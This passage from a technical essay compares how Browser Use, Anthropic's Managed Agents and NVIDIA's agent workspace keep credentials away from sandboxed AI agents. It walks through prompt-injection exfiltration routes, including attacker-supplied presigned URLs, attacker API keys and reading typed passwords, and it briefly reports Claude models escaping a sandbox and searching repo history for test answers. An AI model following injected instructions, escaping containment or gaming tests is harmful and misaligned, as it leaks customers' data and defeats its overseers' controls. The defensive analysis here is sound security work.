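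The server-held history can also serve as an audit log. Cundric lists two calls for the harness, and neither rewrites old messages, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox partway through a session should be unable to change earlier user requests or model replies. Messages sent after the takeover are no more reliable than Open-Inspect's events, because they also come from the sandbox.

Restarting the VM does not remove a prompt injection. If the agent has read a web page with hidden instructions, the page's text is in the saved history, and the control plane will send it to the model again. Someone has to delete those messages or start a new conversation.

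Browser Use has since changed this part. Cundric's *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a follow-up six months later, describes agents that use the model providers' ordinary software libraries, with only the address changed to point to the control plane. The control plane checks the session token, replaces it with the real key, records the usage and forwards the request.

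This lets Browser Use run a standard harness without rewriting its model calls. However, the providers' ordinary interfaces usually require the whole conversation with each call, and the sandbox now keeps its own database. The harness therefore probably assembles the history itself, so a compromised sandbox could send the model an altered version. The control plane still holds a copy for recovery when the sandbox's data is gone.

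### Spending caps

Every model call goes through the control plane, which can add up the cost and refuse further calls once the total reaches a cap. A cap inside the harness would not stop an attacker who controls the harness.

Browser Use's current API reference lists a default budget of $25 for model and search charges in new API sessions. Its release notes, *Session Sharing, Usage Analytics & X402 Pricing*, describe caps that vary by model, up to $100, set because a flat $25 paid for too few runs on expensive models.

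A session's spending cap is less effective if it resets with each follow-up task. Browser Use's *Create Session* documents an older version of the API in which a follow-up without its own limit raised the budget to the amount already spent plus the default, so a session with ten follow-ups could spend many times the default. In the current version, follow-ups keep the existing budget unless the customer sets a new one.

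Customers can also set a monthly cap on each Browser Use API key, but Browser Use calls this a soft limit. It checks the cap against a saved copy of the spending total, so work already running, or starting at the same moment, can finish above the cap. This is a small case of the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised about reusing old checks. A session cap would have the same gap if a sandbox could send fifty calls before the control plane counted the first. The control plane could prevent this by reserving each call's highest possible cost before the call runs, then releasing whatever the call did not use.

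### Moving files with presigned URLs

Browser Use stores files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and the sandbox transfers them by a different route, using presigned URLs. A presigned URL allows one specific operation, such as uploading `prices.csv` to a particular location, until a set time. It contains a signature made with the credentials of someone who has permission for that operation.

An upload in the first micro-VM design works like this:

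1. A program in the sandbox notices that a file in the `/workspace` folder has changed.
2. It sends the file's path to the control plane, along with the session token.
3. The control plane looks up the session and signs an upload URL that is valid only for that session's files.
4. The sandbox uploads the file straight to S3.

Downloads work the same way in reverse. According to AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025), the main reason to use such URLs is that the builder's own servers do not have to carry the data. The sandbox never receives an AWS key, but it gets a direct path to storage, and the control plane cannot inspect the data sent along that path.

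The control plane therefore has to check the request in step 3. Suppose a compromised sandbox requests a URL for `../other-session/prices.csv`. S3 will check the signature and the signer's permissions, but the signer is the control plane, which presumably has access to every session's files. If the control plane signs without checking the path, it becomes a confused deputy and gives the sandbox access to another session's file.

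AWS describes presigned URLs as bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. Unless the storage owner adds a network restriction, a stolen URL works from any computer, so it should expire quickly. AWS considers 60 seconds practical in the right conditions, and Browser Use sets that limit for customers' download links. S3 checks the expiry time only when a transfer begins, so a large download that starts just before the URL expires can still finish.

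An upload can also destroy data. AWS's *Uploading objects with presigned URLs* notes that S3 replaces any existing file with the same name. A hijacked agent could use a valid URL to overwrite a correct spreadsheet with a false one. Keeping old versions of each file would let the customer recover the original.

The audit log is split as well. The control plane can record that it issued a URL, but only S3 can record its use. S3's access logs and CloudTrail, Amazon's record of API activity, can both identify requests made with presigned URLs. An investigator would have to match those records with the control plane's to find the session behind an upload.

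The path to storage has the same weakness as Open-Inspect's path to GitHub. The injected text can include a presigned URL for the attacker's S3 bucket, and the agent can upload the customer's files there if the sandbox's network rules allow connections to any S3 bucket. To prevent this, the rules have to limit the sandbox to Browser Use's buckets.

### What still helps after a full compromise

Cundric lists three steps that harden the sandbox before any agent code runs, as well as the private network around it. We can see what each contributes by assuming the worst case, in which an attacker has full administrator (root) access inside the VM.

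Browser Use first compiles the harness's Python files to bytecode, the lower-level form that Python executes, and deletes the readable originals. This protects the company's code a little by making the harness harder to study, but it does almost nothing to protect the customer's data. An attacker with root access can still read the bytecode from disk or memory, and freely available tools can turn it back into fairly readable Python.

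The second is a privilege drop. The sandbox starts as root, because only root may read the bytecode, and then switches permanently to an ordinary user called `sandbox`. Code running as this user cannot change system files or read those that belong to root, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the VM's kernel can undo this restriction. The privilege drop also does not separate the harness from the agent's code, because both run as `sandbox`.

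The third is to delete the three environment variables after the harness has read them. An agent that lists its environment while debugging will then not print the token into the conversation, and programs it starts will not inherit it. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but an attacker with root access can still find the token in the harness's memory, where it stays because the harness needs it for every request. Linux also keeps a record of the environment each program started with, and deleting a variable later does not change that record.

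Browser Use's open-source library similarly removes variables with names such as `KEY` or `TOKEN` before running the model's code, but Browser Use warns in the documentation that this "is not a sandbox". The code can still read the environment of the user's other processes, including the one that runs the agent. Browser Use advises customers to run untrusted tasks in a container or VM.

Amazon's equipment enforces the private network from outside the VM, so an attacker with root access inside the VM cannot change it. Cundric writes that the VM can talk only to the control plane, although uploads to S3 evidently need a path too. A token copied to a laptop outside the network is useless because the laptop cannot reach the control plane.

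The network does not stop the attacker from using the token inside the sandbox. Cundric does not describe a check that ties a token to one VM, so a token that leaked from another session into the sandbox's files would probably work there too. Such a check would be worth adding.

### A wider network on Amazon's service

By the time of the follow-up, Browser Use had moved its micro-VMs to AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. The session token now arrives with each task instead of starting out in the environment, and Cundric writes that nothing sensitive stays on the VM between runs. During a run, the token is as exposed to an attacker as before.

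The bigger change is to egress. The new sandbox may connect to the control plane, to two Amazon services, and to any public website over HTTPS. It needs the public web access to use presigned URLs and to control its browser, which runs elsewhere. These rules let the agent reach systems outside its VM without going through the control plane, although Cundric still describes the control plane as the only route. A script planted by an injection could send the customer's files to any web server that accepts them.

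The control plane in this version mediates the use of Browser Use's credentials, but not all traffic. Stricter rules would close the easiest route for sending out stolen files, but not every route, because the agent has to visit websites and can type a customer's data into a form on one of them. Gregor Zunic, Browser Use's co-founder, told Unikraft that every session needs "full network access".

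The claim of zero credentials is also slightly inaccurate on AgentCore. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a service inside each VM supplies temporary AWS credentials for the role the VM runs under. AWS warns in its security advice that any code in the VM can request them. Browser Use applies least privilege by limiting the role to downloading the sandbox's own image and writing logs, so someone who stole the credentials could only download that image, which contains the harness, and add false log entries.

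AWS also says that on AgentCore's persistent file systems, the VM stores file permissions but does not enforce them. If Browser Use still relies on switching to an ordinary user, that switch does not protect files in the workspace.

Those files also outlast the VM. AgentCore stops a VM after 15 idle minutes, or after eight hours even if it is active, but the workspace survives until Browser Use updates the runtime or the session has been idle for 14 days. A script that an injection leaves in the workspace will still be there when the session resumes, as with Open-Inspect's saved sandboxes.

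### Passwords for the sites an agent visits

Cundric's motto for both versions is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". This is truer of Browser Use's own keys than of its customers' logins.

Many tasks require the agent to log in somewhere. A customer can give Browser Use a password under an alias, such as `portal-password`, and name the sites where the agent may use it. The agent requests the password by its alias, and Browser Use's server types it into the page. According to the API reference, this lets the agent use a credential without ever seeing it. But Browser Use warns in its guide to secrets that once the server has typed the password, the page can read it, and so can an agent with access to the browser.

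The list of sites still stops an injected agent from having the password typed into an attacker's page. But the agent controls the browser, so it can read the password from the field on the real site and send it elsewhere. A saved browser profile keeps the customer logged in between sessions, which removes the need to type the password. But the agent can then act as the customer without knowing the password, as in the attacks by Trail of Bits. For valuable accounts, the safest choice is probably a separate login with few permissions.

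### What a leaked session token costs

Suppose an attacker can spend $200 an hour on model calls. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the $25 cap, which is Browser Use's current default.

In the first case, the attacker gets a session token. The session ends in one hour, and the customer has already spent $2 of the $25 budget. In the second, the attacker gets the company's key for a model provider on a Friday evening. The key has no spending limit, and nobody notices the theft until Monday morning, 60 hours later.

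| | Session token | Provider key |
|---|---|---|
| Works from | The private network only | Anywhere |
| Time available | 1 hour | 60 hours |
| Budget left | $23 | No limit |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $23 | $12,000 |
| Sessions affected by cancelling it | One | All that use the provider |

The loss from the token is the attacker's spending rate multiplied by the time available ($200) or the remaining budget ($23), whichever is smaller. If the control plane lets ten simultaneous 50-cent calls exceed the cap, the attacker can spend up to $5 more. If the attacker has only copied the token to a computer outside the private network, the loss is zero.

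The spending cap limits the financial loss more than the token's short life does. Without the cap, the token would cost $200, while a capped token that never expired would cost only $23. The short life matters more for protecting data, because the cap does not limit how many of the session's files an attacker can read through the control plane.

An attacker could do more damage than stealing one token by putting an injection on a popular web page, where it may reach many agents at once. A little over 500 sessions like this one would cost as much as the stolen key. A cap for each session should therefore come with an alert for unusual spending across all sessions.

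The table leaves out the value of the customer's data, which could easily exceed $12,000. A session token for an agent working on an unannounced merger may be worth more to an attacker than the provider key.

### The extra hop and the extra services

Cundric admits that this design adds a network hop to every operation and requires the company to deploy three services instead of one. Cundric says the delay is negligible compared with the model's response time, and that any team that runs servers will be familiar with the extra operations work.

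Cundric gives no measurements, but the first point is plausible for model calls, because a trip inside one data centre usually takes a few milliseconds and a model often takes several seconds to respond. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small file requests, since each needs a URL before the transfer can start.

The second drawback, having to keep the control plane running, matters more for a small team. Browser Use can run thousands of agents at once, and it can add copies of the control plane separately from the sandboxes. A team with a dozen agents would gain little from that, but an outage in its control plane would still stop every agent's model calls. For that team, Browser Use's first design may be the better choice, provided the harness runs in a separate process from the API.

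## Anthropic's Managed Agents: the harness runs outside the sandbox

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved its harness out of the sandbox, the opposite of what Browser Use did. Its Managed Agents service runs agents for other companies. A customer picks a model, a prompt and tools, then sends a task. Anthropic supplies the harness and usually the sandbox. The service opened in April 2026 and was still in beta in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

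### One container for everything

The first version kept the harness, the sandbox and the session record in a single container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this let the agent edit files with direct system calls, and the engineers did not have to design interfaces between services.

When a container failed, its session was lost, so engineers had to repair unresponsive containers. They could observe a session only through its WebSocket event stream, where a bug in the harness, a dropped packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but many containers also held customers' data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug them.

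The harness was also designed on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in the same container as the harness. A customer who wanted Claude to use systems in a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The security problem was the same as in the log-file example. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read that environment. An attacker with the credentials could then start new sessions without the first session's restrictions and give them work.

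### Three parts that can fail separately

Anthropic split the container into the harness, the sandbox and the session, which is now an append-only log. Components can add events to the log but cannot change earlier ones.

The harness calls the sandbox through one function, `execute(name, input)`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns a string. The same function can call a customer's own tool or a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data.

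Suppose an agent is running the billing service's tests when its container dies:

1. The call to `execute` fails, and the harness reports this to Claude as an ordinary tool error.
2. If Claude decides to try again, `provision({resources})` builds a new container from a standard recipe.
3. Claude runs the tests again. It still has the conversation, which was never in the container.

Edits that existed only in the dead container are probably gone, because the recipe starts from the original files. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) mentions that the service saves a container's state when its session goes idle. This helps when a session resumes after a pause, but not when a container fails in the middle of a long run.

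A harness crash is easier to repair. The harness writes events to the log with `emitEvent(id, event)` as it runs, so nothing else in it needs saving. After a crash, `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness, which calls `getSession(id)` to fetch the log and continues from the last event.

A crash can still cause the agent to repeat an action. If the agent posts a message in Slack and the harness crashes before logging Slack's response, the log won't show whether the message was sent, so the new harness may send it again. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat.

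The log also helps with tasks too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Harnesses usually summarise or drop older messages, although it is hard to predict which details the model will need later. In Managed Agents the original messages stay in the log, and the harness can fetch any stretch of them with `getEvents()`. An investigator can also read them, even if the model was working from a summary.

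### How far to trust the log

In Open-Inspect, the agent's events come from the sandbox. In Managed Agents, the harness writes them from outside, so code in the sandbox cannot fabricate or erase the record of a command. That code can still return a false result, because the sandbox produces the string that `execute` returns.

Like Open-Inspect's record, the log shows that a program started but not what it did, so a malicious Python package's actions could go unnoticed. A company could install a monitor for this on its own servers, but the security blogger hi120ki found no way to do so in Anthropic's cloud sandboxes (*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, April 2026).

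Anyone with the right API key can also delete the log. Pluto Security (2026), a firm that tested the service from inside a sandbox, found that deleting a session destroys its events, while archiving it keeps them. The firm adds in a companion guide that one API key gave access to every agent, session and log in a workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, with no separate roles for different staff. Someone who stole that key could use the agents and then delete the record of what they did. A company that relies on the log should copy the events to storage that can't be accessed with the key.

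### Two ways to keep a secret from the agent

A pull request needs both a Git token and an OAuth token, which Anthropic keeps away from the agent in different ways. *Managed Agents*, a publicly hosted copy of reference material that Anthropic wrote for Claude Code, describes the steps. The agent first edits the files and pushes a branch with Git. The push uses a repository token that the customer supplied at the start of the session. The agent then opens the pull request by calling a tool on GitHub's MCP server. That call uses an OAuth token from a vault, Anthropic's encrypted credential store.

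The second call works like this:

1. Claude asks for the tool, and the request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
2. The proxy looks in the vaults attached to that session for a credential whose stored address matches the MCP server's.
3. It decrypts the OAuth token, adds it to the request and calls the server.
4. The result comes back to the agent without the token.

The harness never receives the OAuth token either, so a bug in the harness could not leak it. This is stricter than Ubl and Arora's design, which gives the harness access to secrets.

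The vault uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the secret and a second key encrypts the first key. The API accepts new secrets but never returns stored ones. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a vault can also hold keys for command-line tools, and a network proxy adds those keys to outgoing requests. OpenAI offers the same arrangement for its own agents.

Pluto Security concluded that the vault replaces the risk of stolen tokens with the smaller risk of misused tools. But the vault protects only what is stored in it, and the testers could read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt from inside the sandbox. *Managed Agents*, the companion reference on tools, warns that pasting a key into a prompt is even worse, because the key stays in the session's event history.

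A customer can also keep a secret in its own application and give the agent a custom tool that uses it. When Claude calls the tool, the application makes the request with its own key and returns only the result. The sandbox never has the key, but Anthropic's isolation and network rules do not cover the application. If the application forwards whatever the agent requests, it becomes another confused deputy.

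### Can code in the sandbox read the Git token?

According to Anthropic's engineering post, setup uses the repository's token to clone the code and then wires the token "into the local git remote". A remote is the address that Git pushes to and pulls from, and Git stores it in a plain text file. People often write the token into the address itself. If Anthropic did that, any program in the sandbox could read the token by running `git remote -v`. The post's assurance that the agent never handles the token would then mean only that the agent doesn't need to handle it.

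According to the copied reference, however, the token is "never placed inside the container". Pushes and pulls go through a Git proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. The two accounts are consistent if the remote contains the proxy's address and no token. They may also describe different versions of the service.

The independent reviews do not settle whether the token is in the sandbox. hi120ki repeats that setup embeds the token in the Git remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. That conclusion would be wrong if the token were in the remote. Pluto Security's findings concern the vault, the environment and mounted files. Anthropic's current documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, says that API responses will not include the token, but that assurance does not cover the sandbox.

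The proxy account is probably right, because it is much more specific. A customer can check it in a few minutes by attaching a test repository with a disposable token and then searching the repository's `.git` folder and Git's settings for that token.

The answer matters because such a token may give access to more than one repository. Anthropic's documentation lists GitHub's `repo` scope as the requirement for cloning private code, and on GitHub's older type of token that scope covers every repository the owner can access. Leaking a token like that would be about as bad as leaking Open-Inspect's App token. GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to a single repository.

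Even if the proxy works as described, a hijacked agent can push anything the token permits. The customer can limit the damage with GitHub's own rules, for example by requiring a review before anyone changes the main branch.

### Why narrow tokens are not enough

A simpler fix would have been to leave the tokens in the container and give each one very few permissions. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation but objects that it relies on "an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting more capable.

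The same post gives an example of such an assumption becoming outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic made the harness clear the context periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the extra code became unnecessary. A wrong assumption about a token could have much worse consequences.

Even a token that can only push branches to one repository can give an agent access to other credentials. Many companies have a build server that runs the code on every new branch, and some of those servers hold deployment keys. An agent that works this out can push a branch whose build script prints the keys, a risk that the person who limited the token may never have considered.

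Claude models have found routes of this kind. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

Narrow permissions are not sufficient, but they are still needed. The vault stops an agent from copying an OAuth token, but the proxy will still make any call the token permits. hi120ki points out that a vault cannot narrow a token's permissions, so if a Slack token allows both reading channels and posting messages, the vault does too. To limit what the agent can do, the customer has to request fewer permissions when the user first gives consent, or block individual tools.

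### Choosing the right person's vault

A session uses whichever vaults the caller names when creating it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that vaults belong to a whole workspace, so anyone with an API key for the workspace can use any of them.

hi120ki describes what can go wrong. Alice and Bob each store a token for Notion, a note-taking service. Bob starts a session and names Alice's vault, and the agent can now read and change her pages for him. The proxy has done exactly what it should, because nothing in the request shows that the vault belongs to somebody else. This is the Open-Inspect problem in a milder form: each user has a separate credential, but Anthropic leaves it to the customer to match users with credentials.

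The remedy is to keep API keys and Anthropic's console away from ordinary users. Users should instead go through the company's own web application, which checks their identity and picks the vault. hi120ki has published an open-source program that does this. This setup makes the company's web server part of the control plane, so it needs the same care as the rest.

### What the sandbox can still reach

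Pluto Security tested the sandbox's network rules and could not get around them. The container has no working DNS, a firewall blocks direct connections, and all traffic must pass through a proxy that requires a signed token. Any program in the sandbox can read this token, but the proxy rejected it when the testers tried it from another container.

The token did reveal which hosts the sandbox may contact, which is useful to an attacker. The testers had allowed only `api.github.com`, but the list also contained six hosts that Anthropic had added, including `api.anthropic.com` and the error-reporting service `sentry.io`.

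Attackers can steal data through an approved host. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, someone showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's API key and instructions to upload the user's files. Claude sent the files to `api.anthropic.com`, which the network rules allowed, and they were stored in the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token for requests to that host. Managed Agents needs an equivalent check if its sandboxes can reach the same host.

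These limits apply only if the customer turns them on. At the time of the tests, a new agent had unrestricted internet access and could use all eight built-in tools, including the shell, without approval. Only MCP tools required a person's approval.

### A faster first reply

The split also shortened the wait for users. Anthropic measures this as time to first token, the delay between a session accepting work and the model producing the first chunk of text in its reply. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

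In the first version, every session waited for a container to start and for the repository to download, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the harness reads the log and calls the model straight away. The container starts in parallel, or not at all if the session never needs one. The slowest sessions presumably improved most because they had waited for the slowest containers.

Anthropic gives percentages without times, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A 90% cut would save 27 seconds if the slow sessions used to take 30 seconds, but only 1.8 seconds if they took two. The measure also covers only the time to the first word of the reply, and a coding agent still needs its container before it can run a test. According to the copied reference, a session also isn't created until its files and repositories are in place, so coding sessions may have gained less than the average.

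### Moving the sandbox to the customer

Once the harness no longer shared a machine with the agent's code, the sandbox could run almost anywhere. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes, which run on the customer's own servers or with a provider such as Modal or Vercel.

The customer runs a program called a worker, which checks Anthropic's queue for sessions. When Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and posts the result back. This setup moves the sandbox to the customer but leaves most of the control plane with Anthropic.

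| Part | Anthropic's sandbox | Self-hosted sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and session log | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Vault for MCP credentials | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Container or VM, and its isolation | Anthropic | Customer |
| Egress rules | Customer sets them, Anthropic enforces them | Customer |
| Git credentials | Anthropic, during the session | Customer |

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* states that tool inputs and outputs go to Anthropic, because the model has to process them. This qualifies the announcement's promise that files and repositories do not leave the customer's perimeter. If the agent opens a file of customer records, the lines it reads do leave the perimeter.

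In a self-hosted session, the customer has to manage Git credentials because the API rejects requests to attach a GitHub repository. The customer must fetch the code another way, and putting a token in the sandbox to do so recreates the weakness of Anthropic's first design.

Self-hosting also adds a secret, the environment key, which the worker uses to claim sessions and return results. In Anthropic's quickstart, the worker and the agent's commands run on the same host. Code that obtained the key could claim other users' sessions from the same queue or return false results. Daytona, one of the sandbox providers, tells customers to keep the key only on the machine that manages the sandboxes. In its security guidance for self-hosting, Anthropic suggests a separate environment for each group of users whose work other groups should not see. Anthropic checks the key on every request, so cancelling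 it takes effect immediately, but the customer has to notice the theft first.

A later option lets customers host the whole service, which moves the control plane as well.

MCP tunnels, announced with self-hosted sandboxes, let Anthropic's side reach an MCP server inside the customer's network, such as one in front of a private database, without moving any trust zone. A program in that network opens an outgoing connection through Cloudflare, and Anthropic's requests travel inward over it. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* stresses that "outbound-only" describes the connection, not the requests. A firewall that blocks incoming connections will therefore not stop those requests.

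A second layer of encryption keeps Cloudflare from reading the requests, but Cloudflare can still see their timing and size. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the tunnel does not log in to the MCP server. The customer has to set up OAuth on each server. Otherwise, any request that comes through the tunnel can use the tools behind it. Tunnels are still a research preview.

### Inside or outside the sandbox

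Cognition also runs its harness outside the sandbox to keep the harness's secrets away from generated code, the same reason Ubl and Arora give. ZenML's *Building and Deploying Background Coding Agents at Scale* (2026), a summary of the Latent Space conversation with Yan and Murray, adds the practical advantage that the sandbox can be an ordinary development machine with no agent software on it.

Running the harness outside the sandbox makes state more complicated. The conversation is in one system and the files are in another, and the two may not match after a crash. For example, the log may record that the agent edited a file, while the new container has only the original version. When everything runs in one VM, a single snapshot captures both the conversation and the files.

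Ramp runs its agent, Inspect, inside the sandbox for speed, alongside the databases, the test suite and a web browser. Workman (2026), in *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal*, writes that this setup has no network hop between the agent and the tests, and no remote file system to keep in sync. Ramp's team believed that nobody would adopt a background agent slower than one on a laptop. Workman works for Modal, which sells the sandboxes, and gives no measurements for an agent running outside the sandbox.

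The network hop between the harness and the sandbox probably adds little delay. If each tool call took an extra 20 milliseconds, an agent that made 300 calls would lose six seconds over a task that may last half an hour. Slow access to remote files is a stronger objection to keeping the harness outside the sandbox. Cognition found that some of its VMs kept their files on network storage, so a simple text search made a network call for every file. It fixed this by changing the storage, without moving the harness. A harness outside the sandbox can avoid making a call for every file by sending one search command to the sandbox and getting back one answer.

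Browser Use put the harness inside the sandbox to stop its agents and its API from disrupting each other. That is equally a reason to make the harness a separate service, though a small team may find a single VM easier to run.

Anthropic has tried running the agent's loop both inside and outside the sandbox in Cowork. The first version ran it in a VM on the user's computer. No program outside the VM could grant exceptions, so injected text could not get one granted. But when the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic then moved the loop out of the VM. It reports that this had little effect on security, because the VM still restricts the files and network access available to the agent's code.

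A harness inside the sandbox must hold no secrets if it is to be as secure as one outside. It can send model calls through a control plane, as Browser Use does, or use a credential broker, which Ubl and Arora note can be added without restructuring the rest of the system. Either approach prevents generated code from stealing the secrets, but code running under the same user account may still be able to change the harness's files or memory. The control plane therefore has to enforce approvals as well as spending caps, and keep its own log.

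Moving the harness outside the sandbox does not remove the test passwords and customer files from it or close the sandbox's network. The harness also becomes a trusted program that reads whatever a hostile sandbox returns, often for many users. A bug in how it handles a result could give an attacker access to the control plane, whereas the same bug in a harness inside a VM would normally expose one session. An outside harness should therefore have few privileges and be isolated from other users' sessions. Anthropic does part of this by not giving the harness OAuth tokens.

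Neither side has published a test of how often attacks succeed against each design. With the additions above, both should prevent theft about equally well. Running the harness outside the sandbox still gives more control, because code in the sandbox cannot switch off an approval or change the history sent to the model. That control is worth the extra complexity for an agent that can change live systems. For an agent that only proposes code for people to review, Ramp's simpler design may be good enough once the keys are out of the sandbox.

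## NVIDIA's agent workspace: adding credentials at the network boundary

Code in a sandbox often has to call services that require a key, even when the sandbox holds no keys. Browser Use and Anthropic handle this with special requests to the control plane for model calls and certain tools. A credential broker is more general, because any program in the sandbox can call an outside service in the usual way and the broker's proxy adds the key as the request leaves.

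NVIDIA has published the Secure Agent Workspace, a reference design that includes such a broker and that companies can adapt to their own systems. NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs the sandbox and its proxy.

### A workspace for each user

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes moving agents off employees' laptops and into managed virtual machines (VMs), one per user. The work has two phases. Phase I puts controls around each VM: a company login, a firewall that allows only listed destinations, human approval of changes, and central logs. Phase II adds the OpenShell sandbox, the credential proxy, and signed security policies.

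NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* divides the system into seven "planes", three of which matter most for credentials. Plane 5 is the workspace, Plane 6 contains the runtime sandbox and the credential proxy, and Plane 7 receives traffic leaving the workspace. The user's editor or terminal attaches to the workspace but runs none of the agent's work, much like the web frontend in the earlier cases.

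Users connect through what NVIDIA calls the trusted access broker, which is separate from the credential broker. The access broker checks the user's company login, opens an SSH session, and carries the agent's traffic to the company's internal network. If the company cancels someone's access, the access broker must drop that person's session within seconds.

The design has four invariants, rules that should hold whatever the agent does:

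- The agent never sees a provider's real credentials.
- It never reaches a host that is not on the list.
- It cannot change system programs.
- It cannot create sandboxes, change the policy or upgrade its own image.

The firewall outside the VM and OpenShell inside it separately enforce the rule about hosts. NVIDIA states that neither the user nor the agent can request a new host while the agent is running. OpenShell on its own is less strict by default. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell blocks an unlisted host but shows the request to an operator, who can add the host to the running sandbox's policy. The host then stays on the list until someone destroys the sandbox.

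Operators may approve such requests out of habit. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. In the full workspace, the outer firewall would still block a host that an operator approved by mistake, which is a good reason to keep both lists.

The harness shares the VM with the agent's tools, as in Browser Use. NVIDIA mentions a future version with the agent in a separate control plane but leaves it out of the current design.

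### One request through the broker

Suppose the agent working on the billing service wants to read the open issues on GitHub. The developer has stored a GitHub token in OpenShell and attached it to the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how the token gets into requests, and the newer best-practices guide describes the checks around it.

1. **Stand-in key.** The sandbox has an environment variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but it contains a meaningless placeholder. Many programs refuse to run without a key, and the placeholder satisfies them. The agent runs `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.
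2. **Interception.** The sandbox's network has only one way out, which leads to the proxy. A program that ignores its proxy settings cannot connect to anything else.
3. **Destination check.** The proxy looks for a rule that allows this program to contact `api.github.com` on this port. It asks the kernel which program file opened the connection, and refuses if the file has changed since its first use. It also blocks certain internal addresses, such as the one where cloud servers collect their own credentials.
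4. **Decryption.** The proxy poses as GitHub, using a certificate that programs in the sandbox trust. It can now read the request and compare its method and path with the policy.
5. **Header replacement.** The proxy finds the placeholder and puts the real token in its place. If it recognises a placeholder but cannot match it to a secret, it rejects the request with an error.
6. **Forwarding.** The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, sends the request and passes the reply back to `curl`.
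7. **Log entry.** The log records the program, the host and the rule that allowed the connection, with a second entry for the HTTP request.

If the agent had tried to contact an unlisted host, the log would contain something like `DENIED /usr/bin/curl(64) -> httpbin.org:443`, followed by the reason. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* shows entries like this in a standard security format, and a company can export them to its central monitoring system. Exporting them matters because OpenShell writes the log files inside the sandbox and keeps only the last three days' files. By default the agent can read the log folder but not write to it, though an attacker with root access might be able to change the files.

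Two defaults weaken step 4. The proxy checks methods and paths only if the builder has declared which protocol the host uses. Even then, it starts in `audit` mode, which logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules in this mode, then switching to `enforce`, which blocks those requests.

### What the broker has to decrypt

HTTPS encrypts a request's path, headers and body. A firewall can normally still see the host name, because the client sends it unencrypted at the start of the connection. The host name is enough to enforce a list of hosts, but adding a key to a header requires decrypting the whole request.

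The broker does this with its own certificate authority (CA), which issues the certificates that programs use to check a website's identity. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox and configures common tools to trust it. Vercel and Cloudflare do the same. A separate CA limits the damage if someone steals its private key, since the thief could impersonate websites only to that sandbox.

The broker can therefore read everything in the connections it decrypts, including source code, prompts and customer data. OpenShell and Cloudflare's sandboxes decrypt HTTPS connections by default. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a firewall that decrypts only connections to hosts that need it, for example because a rule adds a key. This exposes less data to the proxy, but it also gives the firewall less information about the connections it leaves encrypted.

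This method does not work for some credentials. Some services require the client to prove its identity with its own certificate, and OpenShell has to leave those connections encrypted. Other services, such as Amazon's storage, require a signature calculated from the secret. OpenAI notes that a placeholder cannot produce a valid signature, and advises keeping such a credential in the builder's own application, which can offer the operation to the agent as a tool.

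Databases are another gap because Vercel's firewall cannot add a password to a Postgres connection, although it can restrict which Postgres databases a sandbox reaches. The test-database passwords in Open-Inspect's sandboxes would therefore have to stay there unless the builder put another service in front of the database.

### Whose key goes out

A broker that can add a key to a request also has to handle any key already there. For example, an attacker can plant text that gets the agent to send the attacker's own key. If the broker leaves that key in place, the service stores any data sent with it in the attacker's account.

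Ubl and Arora call this credential substitution. Vercel's broker prevents it by overwriting any header of the same name that the sandbox set. The request then runs under the company's account, even if the agent was told to use a different key.

This works only where a rule applies. Vercel lets the builder restrict a key to certain methods and paths, but a request that matches no rule still goes to the permitted host unchanged. If the rule covers only `POST` requests under `/v1/`, an attacker's key would remain in a request to any other path. The remedy in Vercel's documentation is a final rule that rejects any request the earlier rules did not match.

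Replacing placeholders, as OpenShell does, gives less protection here. A request with the attacker's key contains no placeholder, so the proxy presumably forwards it unchanged. NVIDIA acknowledges that if a model provider's host is on the allowlist, the agent can call it with a stolen or hard-coded key.

OpenShell avoids this by sending model calls to a special address, `inference.local`. The proxy intercepts those calls, and a service outside the sandbox adds the provider key. The sandbox never needs to contact the provider directly, so NVIDIA advises builders to leave model providers off the list. GitHub and most other services have no such address.

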